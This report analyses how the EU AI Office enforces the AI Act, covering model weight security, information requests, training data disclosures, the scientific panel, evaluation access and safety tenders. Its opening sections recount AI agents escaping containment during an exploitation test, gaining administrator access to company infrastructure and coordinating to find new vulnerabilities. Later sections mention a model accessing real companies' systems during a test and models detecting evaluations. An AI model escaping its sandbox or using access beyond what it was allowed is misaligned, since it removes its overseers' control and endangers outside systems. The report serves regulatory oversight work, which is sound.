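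**Model weights.** According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Code of Practice requires signatories to protect a model throughout its life, with measures such as strict control of accounts and multi-factor authentication. The Code also covers insiders. A reviewer now has to treat the company's own agents as possible insiders, because OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to parts of its infrastructure on 19 July. The reviewer needs to find out first whether anyone with that access could have reached stored weights, and then whether the company knows where all its copies are. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down every workload that used the family of research models behind the attack, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

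After the discovery of 5 July, OpenAI repaired the faults it knew about. Agents then found another that neither OpenAI nor the server software's developer had known about. A specialist should therefore be wary when a company responds to an escape with a list of repairs, and should ask what would have happened if each barrier had failed in turn. OpenAI concluded that its security controls must work independently of one another.

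**Offensive capability.** The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model tries to exploit known weaknesses in software. According to Wijk and colleagues, its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. If each target counts equally, a model that honestly solves every possible task would score 60% to 70%, so a provider that reports 55% as evidence of limited ability may have a model that is very capable at hacking. A test that isolates each agent also does not measure what agents can achieve as a group. On the message board, hundreds of agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others.

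An incident investigator also has to establish which model did what, because this may decide whether the AI Act applies. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

Some lawyers and four members of the European Parliament think the Act does not cover testing, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The Commission disagrees, but if it is wrong, its case might depend on the 5%. OpenAI's report describes GPT-5.6 Sol's actions separately and confirms that one of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI could still argue that a version tested without its usual safeguards was a different product from the one it sold.

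### ENISA and access to Mythos

ENISA has network security expertise that the AI Office could use, but it has no power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It advises DG CONNECT and could help most in judging what a model could do to European networks.

That work requires access to the models, which depended on the companies before the Commission's powers began. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being asked, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no agreement. At that point the UK AI Security Institute was the only government body in Europe known to have tested Mythos. The Commission had not decided whether ENISA, the AI Office or another part of DG CONNECT would receive OpenAI's model.

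Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe. But the American government had restricted the model's distribution abroad, and ENISA got permission to test it only after months of negotiation, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic had also cut access to two powerful models to comply with a US national security order. An anonymous EU official told AFP that such a delay could happen again. The EU's July action plan on AI and cybersecurity did not remove its dependence on American models. The plan consisted mostly of recommendations and relied on negotiated access to those models, according to Bertuzzi's *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026).

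Since August the Commission has been able to demand access to a model to evaluate it. That power should be enough when a company is unwilling, but probably not when the company's own government forbids it to comply. The AI Office might then need staff who can negotiate with that government as much as it needs engineers.

The AI Office also has to protect whatever it receives. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). On 22 October, it detected a cyberattack on its systems that used a publicly available AI tool, and it took several applications offline as a precaution. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) adds that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had seen similar activity against other EU bodies. The Commission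 did not say which services the attackers had targeted, and there is no public sign that they reached the AI Office. Even so, a provider asked to hand over model weights could reasonably ask how the Commission would protect them, and the Office's security specialists have to be able to answer.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. It most likely sent the first information requests on 24 August 2026, the date given by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. Mondaq probably used the date of the public announcement. Henna Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29 and 30 August, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI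 powers* (The Star, 2026), and the Commission confirmed them on 1 September.

Accounts of their legal form also differ. The documents were titled "Simple request for information", yet Mondaq calls them legally binding. Both descriptions can be correct, because "simple" presumably means that the Office wrote to the companies without first adopting a formal decision. Companies can ignore such a request about AI systems, but the Commission can fine model providers for not answering, according to Mondaq. A provider that refused to answer might have cited the title in its defence, but Virkkunen said in November that all the companies had replied to the security requests, DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports.

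The requests fell into two groups. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data, while developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety and security. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) lists the main subjects of the second group:

- protection of the models and of the buildings and equipment that house them
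- measures against theft of a model by people or by other AI systems
- the access that outside evaluators receive, and what the company does with their safety recommendations
- monitoring of how people use a model after its release

Virkkunen later told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The requests therefore addressed weights and containment directly, and offensive capability through the work of outside evaluators. Of the four kinds of work, the published descriptions covered incident investigation least.

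On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. It asked how many had occurred, which of them affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports but that these did not give a full picture. She said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

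It is worrying that in November the Commission still had to ask how many incidents there had been. But it is a good question, because a company can answer it only by searching its old records for escapes that nobody noticed at the time. The engineers who assess the reply will have to ask how thorough that search was, as Wijk and colleagues did with their first set of transcripts. In late November the Commission was still gathering information. Several organisations, including Pour Demain, urged EU leaders in an open letter to move on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removing models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to independently check providers' claims about computing power and test results.

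### Which risks should come first?

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for strict enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models. She suggested that it might start with cyber risks, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control merely because they had not yet produced a visible "warning shot".

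Regulators also have to divide their attention between security incidents and other harms. In November, members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed both AI agents and AI companions as possible subjects for their advice. A companion chatbot that makes lonely users dependent on it will rarely cause an outage or trigger an alert.

Incident investigations could take up all of the security team's time. Suppose that the Office has six security specialists, each with 200 working days a year, and that a full investigation takes five people three months, or about 300 person-days. Four investigations would then use up all 1,200 days, leaving nobody to check how the other providers protect their weights. Four developers have already been linked to such incidents in 2026. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, Borak names Meta, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules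 Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google model accessed the systems of three real companies during a test.

The first round of requests suggests that this has not happened across the whole Office, since the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies and the security questions to a smaller group. Biologists would still have time for their own field. But lawyers, paralegals and managers work on every kind of case, so a long dispute over a hacking incident could delay a biological risk case even if the biologists had finished their part months earlier.

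## Copyright expertise and training data disclosures

In August 2026, the AI Office sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies. According to Mondaq, these companies had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal compliance talks. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, suggests that a company could have received the questions for missing only one of these steps, for example if it had joined the talks but not published a summary. Virkkunen did not name the recipients.

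Each company had to explain how it complies with EU copyright rules and supply a detailed summary of its training data. The AI Act requires the provider to publish this summary, so sending it to the Office is not enough.

No public source reports how many companies answered the copyright questions, what they sent, or whether the Office was satisfied. Virkkunen said in November that all the companies had replied, but that statement concerned the security requests. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not answering, according to Euractiv. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative, but thinks the Office now expects providers to have their documents ready.

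*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary that followed the official template, seven months after the duty to publish one began.

### What the Office checks and what a court decides

EU copyright law allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless rightsholders have reserved their rights. For material on the open web, they can reserve them with a machine-readable opt-out. A provider that wants to mine reserved works needs permission, as the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) explains.

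The AI Office can check whether a provider has a copyright policy, whether the policy includes a way to find and respect opt-outs, and whether the training data summary follows the template.

The AI Office does not decide whether a provider infringed the copyright in a particular work. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) cites Recital 108 of the AI Act for this limit. When the Office supervises providers' training content summaries, it will not perform a "work-by-work assessment" or check whether a provider used specific content.

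Suppose a novelist believes that a company trained a model on her book without permission. The AI Office can have the company fined for lacking a copyright policy, but the fine would bring her no money and would not establish that the company copied her book. A national court can decide whether the company copied it, whether an exception covered the copying, and what the company owes her. The company could lose in court even if it had published a flawless summary of its training data, and it could still be fined for not publishing one if it won.

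The limit is harder to place when the Office investigates opt-outs, because someone has to look at what a crawler (a program that collects web pages automatically) took. Checking whether the crawler obeyed the instructions on 150 websites probably stays within the limit, because it requires no opinion on who owns the material, but searching the training data for one named novel probably goes beyond it. A provider's lawyers may object to any inspection of the data, so the Office's lawyers would be wise to base their requests on how the provider collects data rather than on particular works.

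### The template, heading by heading

Providers must use the Commission's template, which covers all stages of training. The table groups the template's headings. The last two columns are inferences from what each heading requires.

| Heading | What the provider discloses | What a copyright lawyer can judge | What needs an engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.1–1.2 Provider and model** | Contacts, model versions, release date, any model it modified | Which deadline applies | Whether a "new version" is really a new model |
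| **1.3 Overall data** | Types of content, broad size ranges, latest collection date, languages | Whether the description is too vague to help rightsholders | Whether sizes and dates match the training records |
| **2.1 Public datasets** | Names and links for large datasets, a general description of the others | Whether a dataset's licence allows training | The size of each dataset after filtering, and the origin of its contents |
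| **2.2.1 Licensed datasets** | Whether the provider has licences, and for what types of content | Whether the licensor held the rights and the licence covers training | Whether the provider used only the licensed files |
| **2.2.2 Other private datasets** | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Whether the supplier could lawfully pass on the material | Where the supplier's files came from |
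| **2.3 Crawled data** | Crawlers, their behavior, dates, types of site, main domains | Whether a site had validly reserved its rights | Crawler logs and the ranking of domains |
| **2.4 User data** | Whether the provider trained on user data, and from which services | Whether users could license what they uploaded | Which product databases supplied the data |
| **2.5 Synthetic data** | The AI models that generated it | Whether generated text conceals a protected source | Records showing which model produced which data |
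| **2.6 Other sources** | A narrative description, for example of scanned books | Whether the provider could lawfully copy them | Scanning and delivery records |
| **3.1 Opt-outs** | Measures taken and protocols followed | Whether the measures meet the legal standard | Whether the crawler followed them |
| **3.2 Illegal content** | A general description of how the provider avoids or removes it | Whether the measures cover the relevant kinds of illegal content | How often the filters miss known examples |

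Companies and regulators can disagree about whether a model is new. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish training data summaries for models they released before 2 August 2025, and may leave justified gaps where information is unavailable or too hard to retrieve. A company might therefore prefer to call a recent model an update of an old one. To check such a claim, an engineer can compare the two models' weights and training records.

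The size ranges under heading 1.3 reveal little, because a provider that trained on 11 trillion tokens of text ticks the same box as one that trained on 40 trillion. The template also does not require providers to disclose the proportions of books, news and computer code, so the Office would need the underlying records to check them.

### Tracing datasets and crawled pages

A provider must name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning it makes up more than 3% of all public data of the same type used in training. At most 33 datasets of any one type can exceed that threshold.

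For example, a provider might use public datasets containing 10 trillion tokens of text, which puts the threshold at 300 billion. A collection of 200,000 books averaging 130,000 tokens each would contain 26 billion tokens, or 0.26% of the total. The provider could describe the collection in general terms without naming it, even though it might matter more to novelists than anything else in the summary.

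Providers measure a dataset's size after filtering, so an engineer has to check the filtering too. If two datasets contain many of the same documents, which one counts as large can depend on the order in which the provider removes duplicates. The Commission tells providers not to split datasets to keep them below the threshold, but a reviewer can detect splitting only by seeing how the files were originally packaged.

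Establishing where training data came from usually takes both a lawyer and an engineer. A lawyer who reads "a collection of literary texts" in a disclosure can see that copyright may be a problem. An engineer can compare the files' digital fingerprints with those of known pirate libraries and trace download records to the original source. The lawyer then decides whether that source had the right to share the files.

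Web data is similarly difficult to review. Providers must list the main domains crawled by them or on their behalf. A provider that downloads data from Common Crawl, a public web archive, reports it as a public dataset and does not have to list the domains. Two companies that trained on the same newspaper may therefore disclose very different amounts about it. The reviewer also has to check that a supposedly independent crawl was not made on the provider's behalf.

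The list of domains covers the top 10%, ranked by how much content the provider took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If a large provider crawled 4 million domains, it would list 400,000. The list would probably include a national newspaper but not a poet's own website. The newspaper would learn only that the crawler took material from its domain, not which articles it took.

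### Machine-readable opt-outs

The most familiar opt-out tool is robots.txt, a text file in which a website tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Signatories of the Code's copyright chapter have promised to use crawlers that respect it, and to follow other suitable protocols that standards bodies adopt or an EU process identifies. In its reply to Parliament, the European Commission said it was running such a process to agree on acceptable protocols.

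An engineer checking compliance needs the crawler's logs, which list the pages it fetched, when it fetched them and the name it used. For each site in a sample, the engineer finds the robots.txt file that applied on that date, perhaps in a web archive, and checks whether it disallowed the fetched pages. If the crawler ignored 2% of the opt-outs, a random sample of 150 sites with opt-outs would contain at least one violation about 95% of the time. The sample should come from the logs because the published list leaves out small sites.

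A violation in the logs may have an innocent explanation. The website's owner may have blocked one of the provider's crawlers by name and forgotten another, or changed the site's file an hour before the visit, while the crawler was using a saved copy. An engineer can establish these facts, and a lawyer then has to judge whether they excuse the provider.

Even when the logs are clear, it can be legally uncertain whether a publisher's opt-out applies. Suppose a crawler copies a news site in March, the publisher opts out in June, and the provider trains on the stored copy in September. A regulator can establish the order of events from the logs, but not which date determines whether the opt-out applied.

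Another weakness is that robots.txt applies to websites rather than individual works. A songwriter can block crawlers from her own site, but her lyrics may also appear on a fan site that allows them. The Commission has been studying a registry that would use digital fingerprints to recognise a work wherever it appears. Engineers would have to judge how reliably the fingerprints matched altered or partial copies, and lawyers would have to judge whether a registry entry was a valid reservation of rights.

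The Commission accepts that it is ultimately for the EU's Court of Justice to decide what an opt-out means. When the Commission replied to Parliament, the Court had a pending case on the text and data mining exception, C-250/25. Until the Court rules, the AI Office has to enforce a duty whose exact scope is unsettled. Its case is strongest against a provider that ignored a clear robots.txt instruction it had promised to follow.

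### Memorised text in the Munich case against OpenAI

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The case shows how technical evidence can help prove infringement. Memorisation here means that a model can reproduce text from its training data.

GEMA's evidence came from simple prompts, such as asking for the lyrics of a named song. ChatGPT answered with large parts of the original texts, almost word for word. The court thought the answers were too long and complex to be a coincidence, according to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*. The court also relied on scientific studies showing that training data can remain in a model's parameters. GEMA did not have to show where in the model the lyrics were stored.

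OpenAI agreed that it had used the lyrics in training, which gave GEMA an advantage that other rightsholders may lack. The parties therefore argued mainly about what this use meant in law. If a provider denied using a work, the rightsholder would have to rely much more on the same test.

BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability* reports OpenAI's argument that a model produces probabilities and that the software choosing the words adds randomness. An engineer would find this only partly convincing, because if random choices still produce the same lyrics repeatedly, the model must assign those words very high probabilities. An engineer with access to the weights could measure those probabilities directly.

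In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly for GEMA in its case against OpenAI. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court treated both the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics in its answers as copies. In the court's view, the text and data mining exception could cover the copying needed to prepare a training dataset, but not the copying that happens when the model memorises a text.

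OpenAI has appealed the judgment. Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expected the appeal to focus on whether memorisation counts as reproduction. In April 2026, Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026) reported OpenAI's view that the court misunderstood how models work, because they learn statistical relationships and do not store copies that users can retrieve. No public report of an appeal ruling has appeared, so the judgment could still be overturned.

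The same court ruled mostly for GEMA again in July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno. According to a summary of the ruling published by DATEV, a German software company, GEMA entered each song's original lyrics, title and a musical style, but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno blamed the resemblance partly on those detailed prompts. A good way to test that defence would be to enter equally detailed prompts for songs the model had never seen and measure how close the results came to the originals.

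A test for memorised text needs similar controls. The engineer has to switch off web search, because otherwise the chatbot might look up the lyrics. Filters on the model's answers can cause the opposite error by hiding text the model has memorised.

The length of a reproduced text matters because a model can sometimes predict the next word without having memorised it. If it had a 50% chance of predicting each word correctly, it would reproduce a 60-word verse by luck about once in a quintillion attempts. With a 90% chance per word, as in a verse full of clichés, it would do so about once in 560 attempts. These figures treat each prediction as independent, which is only a rough approximation, but they show why reproducing a long and unusual text is much better evidence of memorisation than reproducing a familiar refrain.

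Testing whether a model can recite a work gives limited evidence about its training data. Models reproduce only part of what they were trained on, so a model's failure to recite a book does not show that the provider left it out. When a model does recite famous lyrics, which appear on hundreds of websites, the result does not reveal which site the provider copied or whether that site had opted out.

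These tests may be more useful to courts than to the AI Office. If a model can reproduce long passages from a newspaper and its summary mentions no news sites, the Office has a good reason to ask how the provider compiled the summary. But it would have to avoid checking particular articles. It has more freedom to test whether signatories keep their promise, in the Code's copyright chapter, to take steps to reduce the risk of infringing outputs. An engineer could measure how often a model repeats long passages, and nobody would have to rule on whether each passage infringes copyright.

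### Who supplies the copyright expertise?

No public source identifies who provides the AI Office's copyright expertise. Unit A2 may already employ copyright lawyers, although it did not ask for any when recruiting in July.

The most likely source of copyright expertise is staff elsewhere in DG CONNECT who work on copyright policy. The Commission already needs people who understand the subject because it is reviewing its 2019 copyright directive and has been working on opt-out protocols and the possible registry. These staff would be well placed to judge a copyright policy, but they may not have learned to read a crawler's logs through their work on legislation.

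The EU Intellectual Property Office, the agency that registers EU trade marks and designs, could share its knowledge of registries and rights information. Contractors could examine datasets or design tests for memorisation. No public source shows that either currently reviews training data summaries for the AI Office.

The Office can also use published research. Blankvoort and colleagues developed a framework for both developers and the Commission to use in grading training data summaries. They applied it to five summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and four passed. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss model, received top marks throughout, while the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. Such a framework would help a small team treat more than 30 companies consistently. It can show that a summary is detailed and well organised, but not that its contents are true.

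For that, the Office needs someone who has built large training datasets, and such people are probably harder to recruit than copyright lawyers.

### How much detail is enough?

Rightsholders want enough information to sell licences or go to court. Open Future's *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* objected to the AI Office's early plan to name only the main or large datasets, arguing that people cannot properly exercise their rights without a complete list. The French copyright council CSPLA (2024) made an economic argument, observing that data is the only input to AI whose commercial value anyone disputes.

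The Commission kept the size threshold in the final template. It replied that the Act requires only a "summary", which Recital 107 describes as generally comprehensive but not technically detailed, so a list of individual works would go beyond the law. It recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a domain missing from the published list, but this is voluntary. In its reply to Parliament, the Commission also promised to explore further ways for rightsholders to get the information they need and to investigate measures that would help them enforce their rights.

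Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosing what a dataset contains does not create accountability while the practices, standards and reasoning behind it stay hidden. A copyright reviewer could indeed learn more from a company's rules for selecting and filtering data than from another thousand domain names on a disclosed list.

Those rules are also what companies most want to keep secret. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, on a similar Californian law, explains that many developers regard the selection, mix and cleaning of their data as a "secret recipe". They fear competitors could use detailed disclosures to copy their training methods. The Commission's template therefore requires less detail about licensed and private data than about public datasets, and does not require the exact mix of sources.

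Trade secrets are a good reason not to publish full details of a model's training data, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator bound by confidentiality. The AI Office can request records that the public summary leaves out. But rightsholders usually cannot see these records, and the Office will not check them for individual works.

Providers also complain about the work involved. Génération-NT's *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement* reports that companies say the task is technically complex and that they cannot trace every source precisely. The Commission responded by allowing broad size ranges, a shorter domain list for small companies and more time for older models. It also lets providers omit some details that are impracticable to obtain.

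The burden argument is fair for old datasets that passed through many hands, but it is a weak reason to publish nothing. Blankvoort and colleagues point out that small open-source teams produced good summaries. A provider that cannot say where its data came from will also struggle to show that it respected opt-outs. When a provider makes this argument, the reviewer should ask how its copyright policy worked in practice, and then ask for the crawler logs.

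## Outside experts appointed by the European Commission

The European Commission can use specialists it does not employ. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, and contractors develop tests for it. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf under Article 92 of the AI Act.

### The scientific panel

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, two months before its enforcement powers began. Members have experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of AI on society, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The call for applicants covered fields including model evaluation, risk assessment, technical safeguards and misuse, according to a summary by MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority. ELLIS (2026), a network of European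 AI researchers, says ten of the panel's members belong to it. The Advisory Forum, appointed the same day, is a separate and larger body of 174 people, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026), and companies can sit on it.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. Members serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, which leaves up to 12 seats for others. The panel can therefore include some of the American and British researchers whom the Commission cannot hire as staff. Each of these 30 countries should have between one and three members if it has suitable applicants. If five of the best candidates come from one country, the Commission may have to reject two.

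Members receive no salary. The Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, and only if it has appointed them as rapporteur (the member who leads the task) or contributor. It also covers their travel costs. A member who prepared a warning on her own initiative would apparently not be paid for it.

During their term, panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rule covers providers of any AI system, so a professor who advises a medical software company might have to give up the contract. It does not exclude former employees of AI companies, which is sensible because few other people have trained a frontier model. Members must also declare their interests, including relevant circumstances of close family, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations.

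### Alerts and their limits

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if it thinks a model meets the legal conditions for systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The second kind of alert can lead the Commission to place a model under the stricter rules even if the provider has never notified the Commission of it.

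An alert needs the votes of more than half the panel's members, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The Office can ask for more information first. Once the alert is complete, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. If it acts, a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise it on the measures.

The European Commission justifies the majority rule by pointing to the consequences an alert can have for a provider. The rule protects companies from alerts based on one member's personal theory, but a chemist who finds that a model gives a dangerous answer must also persuade 30 colleagues, most of whom probably know little chemistry. In an urgent case, she would do better to contact the Office directly by phone.

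The panel also has limited access to evidence. A rapporteur who wants a provider's documents needs the support of a third of the members, and the Office must then agree that the request is necessary and proportionate. Only the rapporteur and the contributors may read what the provider sends. If they are a team of three, at least 28 of the 31 members voting for an alert would have to rely on their colleagues' account of the confidential documents.

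The rules make the panel more independent of companies than of the Office. The Office helps run the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure, and decides what happens to the panel's alerts and requests for documents. However, members can start work on an alert at any time, and the Office must report regularly to the AI Board on the document requests it receives and its decisions on them.

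The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, runs the secretariat together with the AI Office. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest and processes requests for help from national authorities. The Joint Research Centre could also contribute to testing, since it hosts the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, one of the Office's partners for evaluating models.

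National requests could take up much of the panel's time. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, said in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing technical experts to better-paying companies, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The Office can refuse a national request if it is unnecessary or disproportionate, and must consider the panel's capacity. Panel members have other jobs. If each could spare 20 days a year, the panel would provide 1,200 days, equivalent to six full-time staff.

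### What access the Commission can demand

Panel members and other outsiders can also test models for the European Commission. Its Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 governs these evaluations, whoever carries them out, and Article 2 covers access to the model.

The Commission can ask for a programming interface, internal access, source code, model weights, or access to the computers that host the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. This would probably let a researcher look for signs inside the model that it has detected a test, suppress them, and see whether its behaviour changes. The Commission can demand every level of access that the provider's employees have, and more if the evaluation needs it.

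Access to a model must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a provider could reasonably object to handing over the weights for a memorisation test that needs only word probabilities.

The formal decision must also specify the tools, components, conditions of access and deadline. A demand for "whatever your employees use" might be too vague, so officials could first send a request for information to get a list of internal model versions and testing tools, then choose from it.

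The decision may also set minimum technical requirements. In the invented Varga case, 40 attempts of up to 500 actions each could require 20,000 responses from the model. At ten seconds per response, the attempts would take more than two days if run one after another, but less than six hours if run ten at once. A provider that limited the testers to one request at a time could seriously delay a large evaluation without refusing anything. Article 2 forbids technical or other constraints that materially impede the work.

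The Commission can also require the provider to stop logging how the testers use the model when necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the test prompts would see what the investigators suspect and might train the next version of the model to pass.

But switching off the logs removes a record that both sides could check. If the provider later disputes the result, the Commission will have to rely on its own transcripts. A software engineer should therefore set up tamper-resistant recording before the first run.

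### Choosing and supervising an expert

Article 4 gives the Commission three ways to select an expert. It can publish a call for expressions of interest and put suitable applicants on a standing list, from which it can later appoint people without running another selection. It can appoint a member of the scientific panel directly. Or it can run a public procurement procedure under the EU's financial rules.

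How the Commission recruits experts makes a large difference to speed. It took 350 days to appoint the panel's members after its call for them. A new call would be of little use if a dangerous model were already on sale, so the Commission would probably turn to the panel or a standing list. A panel member who takes on an evaluation may have to give up a related task on the panel.

When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent of AI providers, Article 3 requires it to consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources. It must also consider contracts over at least the previous 12 months with the provider under investigation or any other provider. None of these factors automatically excludes an expert. A strict ban might have left the Commission with few experienced evaluators, since many have tested models under agreements with the models' developers. Such an agreement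 can be a contractual relationship even without payment, as when METR receives free access to a model.

The Commission must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before. The regulation gives no reason, but an organisation that depends on Commission contracts may be tempted to find what the Commission suspects. This requirement makes it harder to build up experience with one trusted evaluator, because each appointment adds to the history the Commission must weigh.

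The Commission must assess an expert's information security before appointing them. The expert must maintain adequate protection throughout the work and keep the provider's secrets. Under the regulation, experts can also qualify by having "access to" outside security protocols. A three-person university team that could hardly protect a frontier model's weights from a foreign intelligence service on its own might therefore work in the secure testing environments that the Commission is building.

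A provider can object to an appointed expert by sending "reasoned observations", but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if these observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. It may also do so if the expert's security fails or a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence. Article 3 does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers an objection.

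The bar for companies to object to an expert is high, with good reason, since a veto would let them reject the evaluators most likely to find problems. But a provider whose objection fails may raise it again in court. If the expert had advised a rival eight months earlier, the provider could presumably argue that the Commission had given that contract too little weight. Lawyers should therefore record why they considered the expert independent at the time. They might also correct the regulation, because the clause on ending an appointment refers to the wrong paragraph for objections.

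### The €9 million tender

The Commission started buying technical help a year before it could enforce the rules. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reported that in July 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts to support the AI Office, due by 25 August and funded by the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. The notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. Five cover particular systemic risks, and the sixth covers software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents on complex tasks.

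The values below are from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) and add up to the official total of €9,080,000.

| Lot | Value | Contractors known from their own announcements |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (leader), SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors |
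| 2. Cyber offence | €2 million | None known |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | None known |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor for red teaming |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
| 6. Interface for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | None known |

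Technopolis Group does not mention a lot number, but the project it describes matches the fifth lot. It runs until the end of 2028.

Contractors on the five risk lots have similar tasks. They hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and at what threshold the danger becomes serious. They then develop new tests, fit existing public ones into the same framework, and write a standard procedure for assessing the results. They also brief the Office on new models and incidents and, when asked, carry out complex evaluations such as red teaming and uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help.

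The Commission will keep the new tests private. Once questions become public, a company may train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score will then be weak evidence of what the model can do. Private tests avoid this but make the results harder for outsiders to check. If the Commission relies on a private test in a case, it may have to show the questions to the provider's outside experts under confidentiality terms.

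FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, announced its contract in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The consortium it leads is to supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models over three years. SecureBio (2026) will add its existing Virology Capabilities Test to the Commission's framework, write new biology tests to fill gaps, and measure how human experts perform on them. The expert scores matter because a model scoring 45% would be alarming if trained virologists averaged 22%, but much less so if they averaged 90%.

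No results from the contracts are public, so it is too early to judge the work, but the choice of contractors offers some evidence. SamuelK, who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, had complained that AI tenders usually went to the same consultants, most of whom had "no idea about the issues involved". He had a commercial interest in encouraging more bids. At least for the first lot, the Commission chose organisations that specialise in AI safety and biological threats.

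The €1.8 million budget is modest for work on this scale. If it were spread evenly over three years and shared equally among the six organisations on the first lot, each would receive €100,000 a year. That is roughly enough for one specialist, but probably not for a large uplift study as well.

### Should the Commission outsource this work?

The best reason to use outsiders is that the Office needs some skills only occasionally. It may need a radiation specialist for a few weeks a year, and few would move to Brussels for that. A contractor can work for several clients and is not bound by the Commission's pay scales. The UK AI Security Institute also buys in research and evaluation work, even though it is known for its own technical staff.

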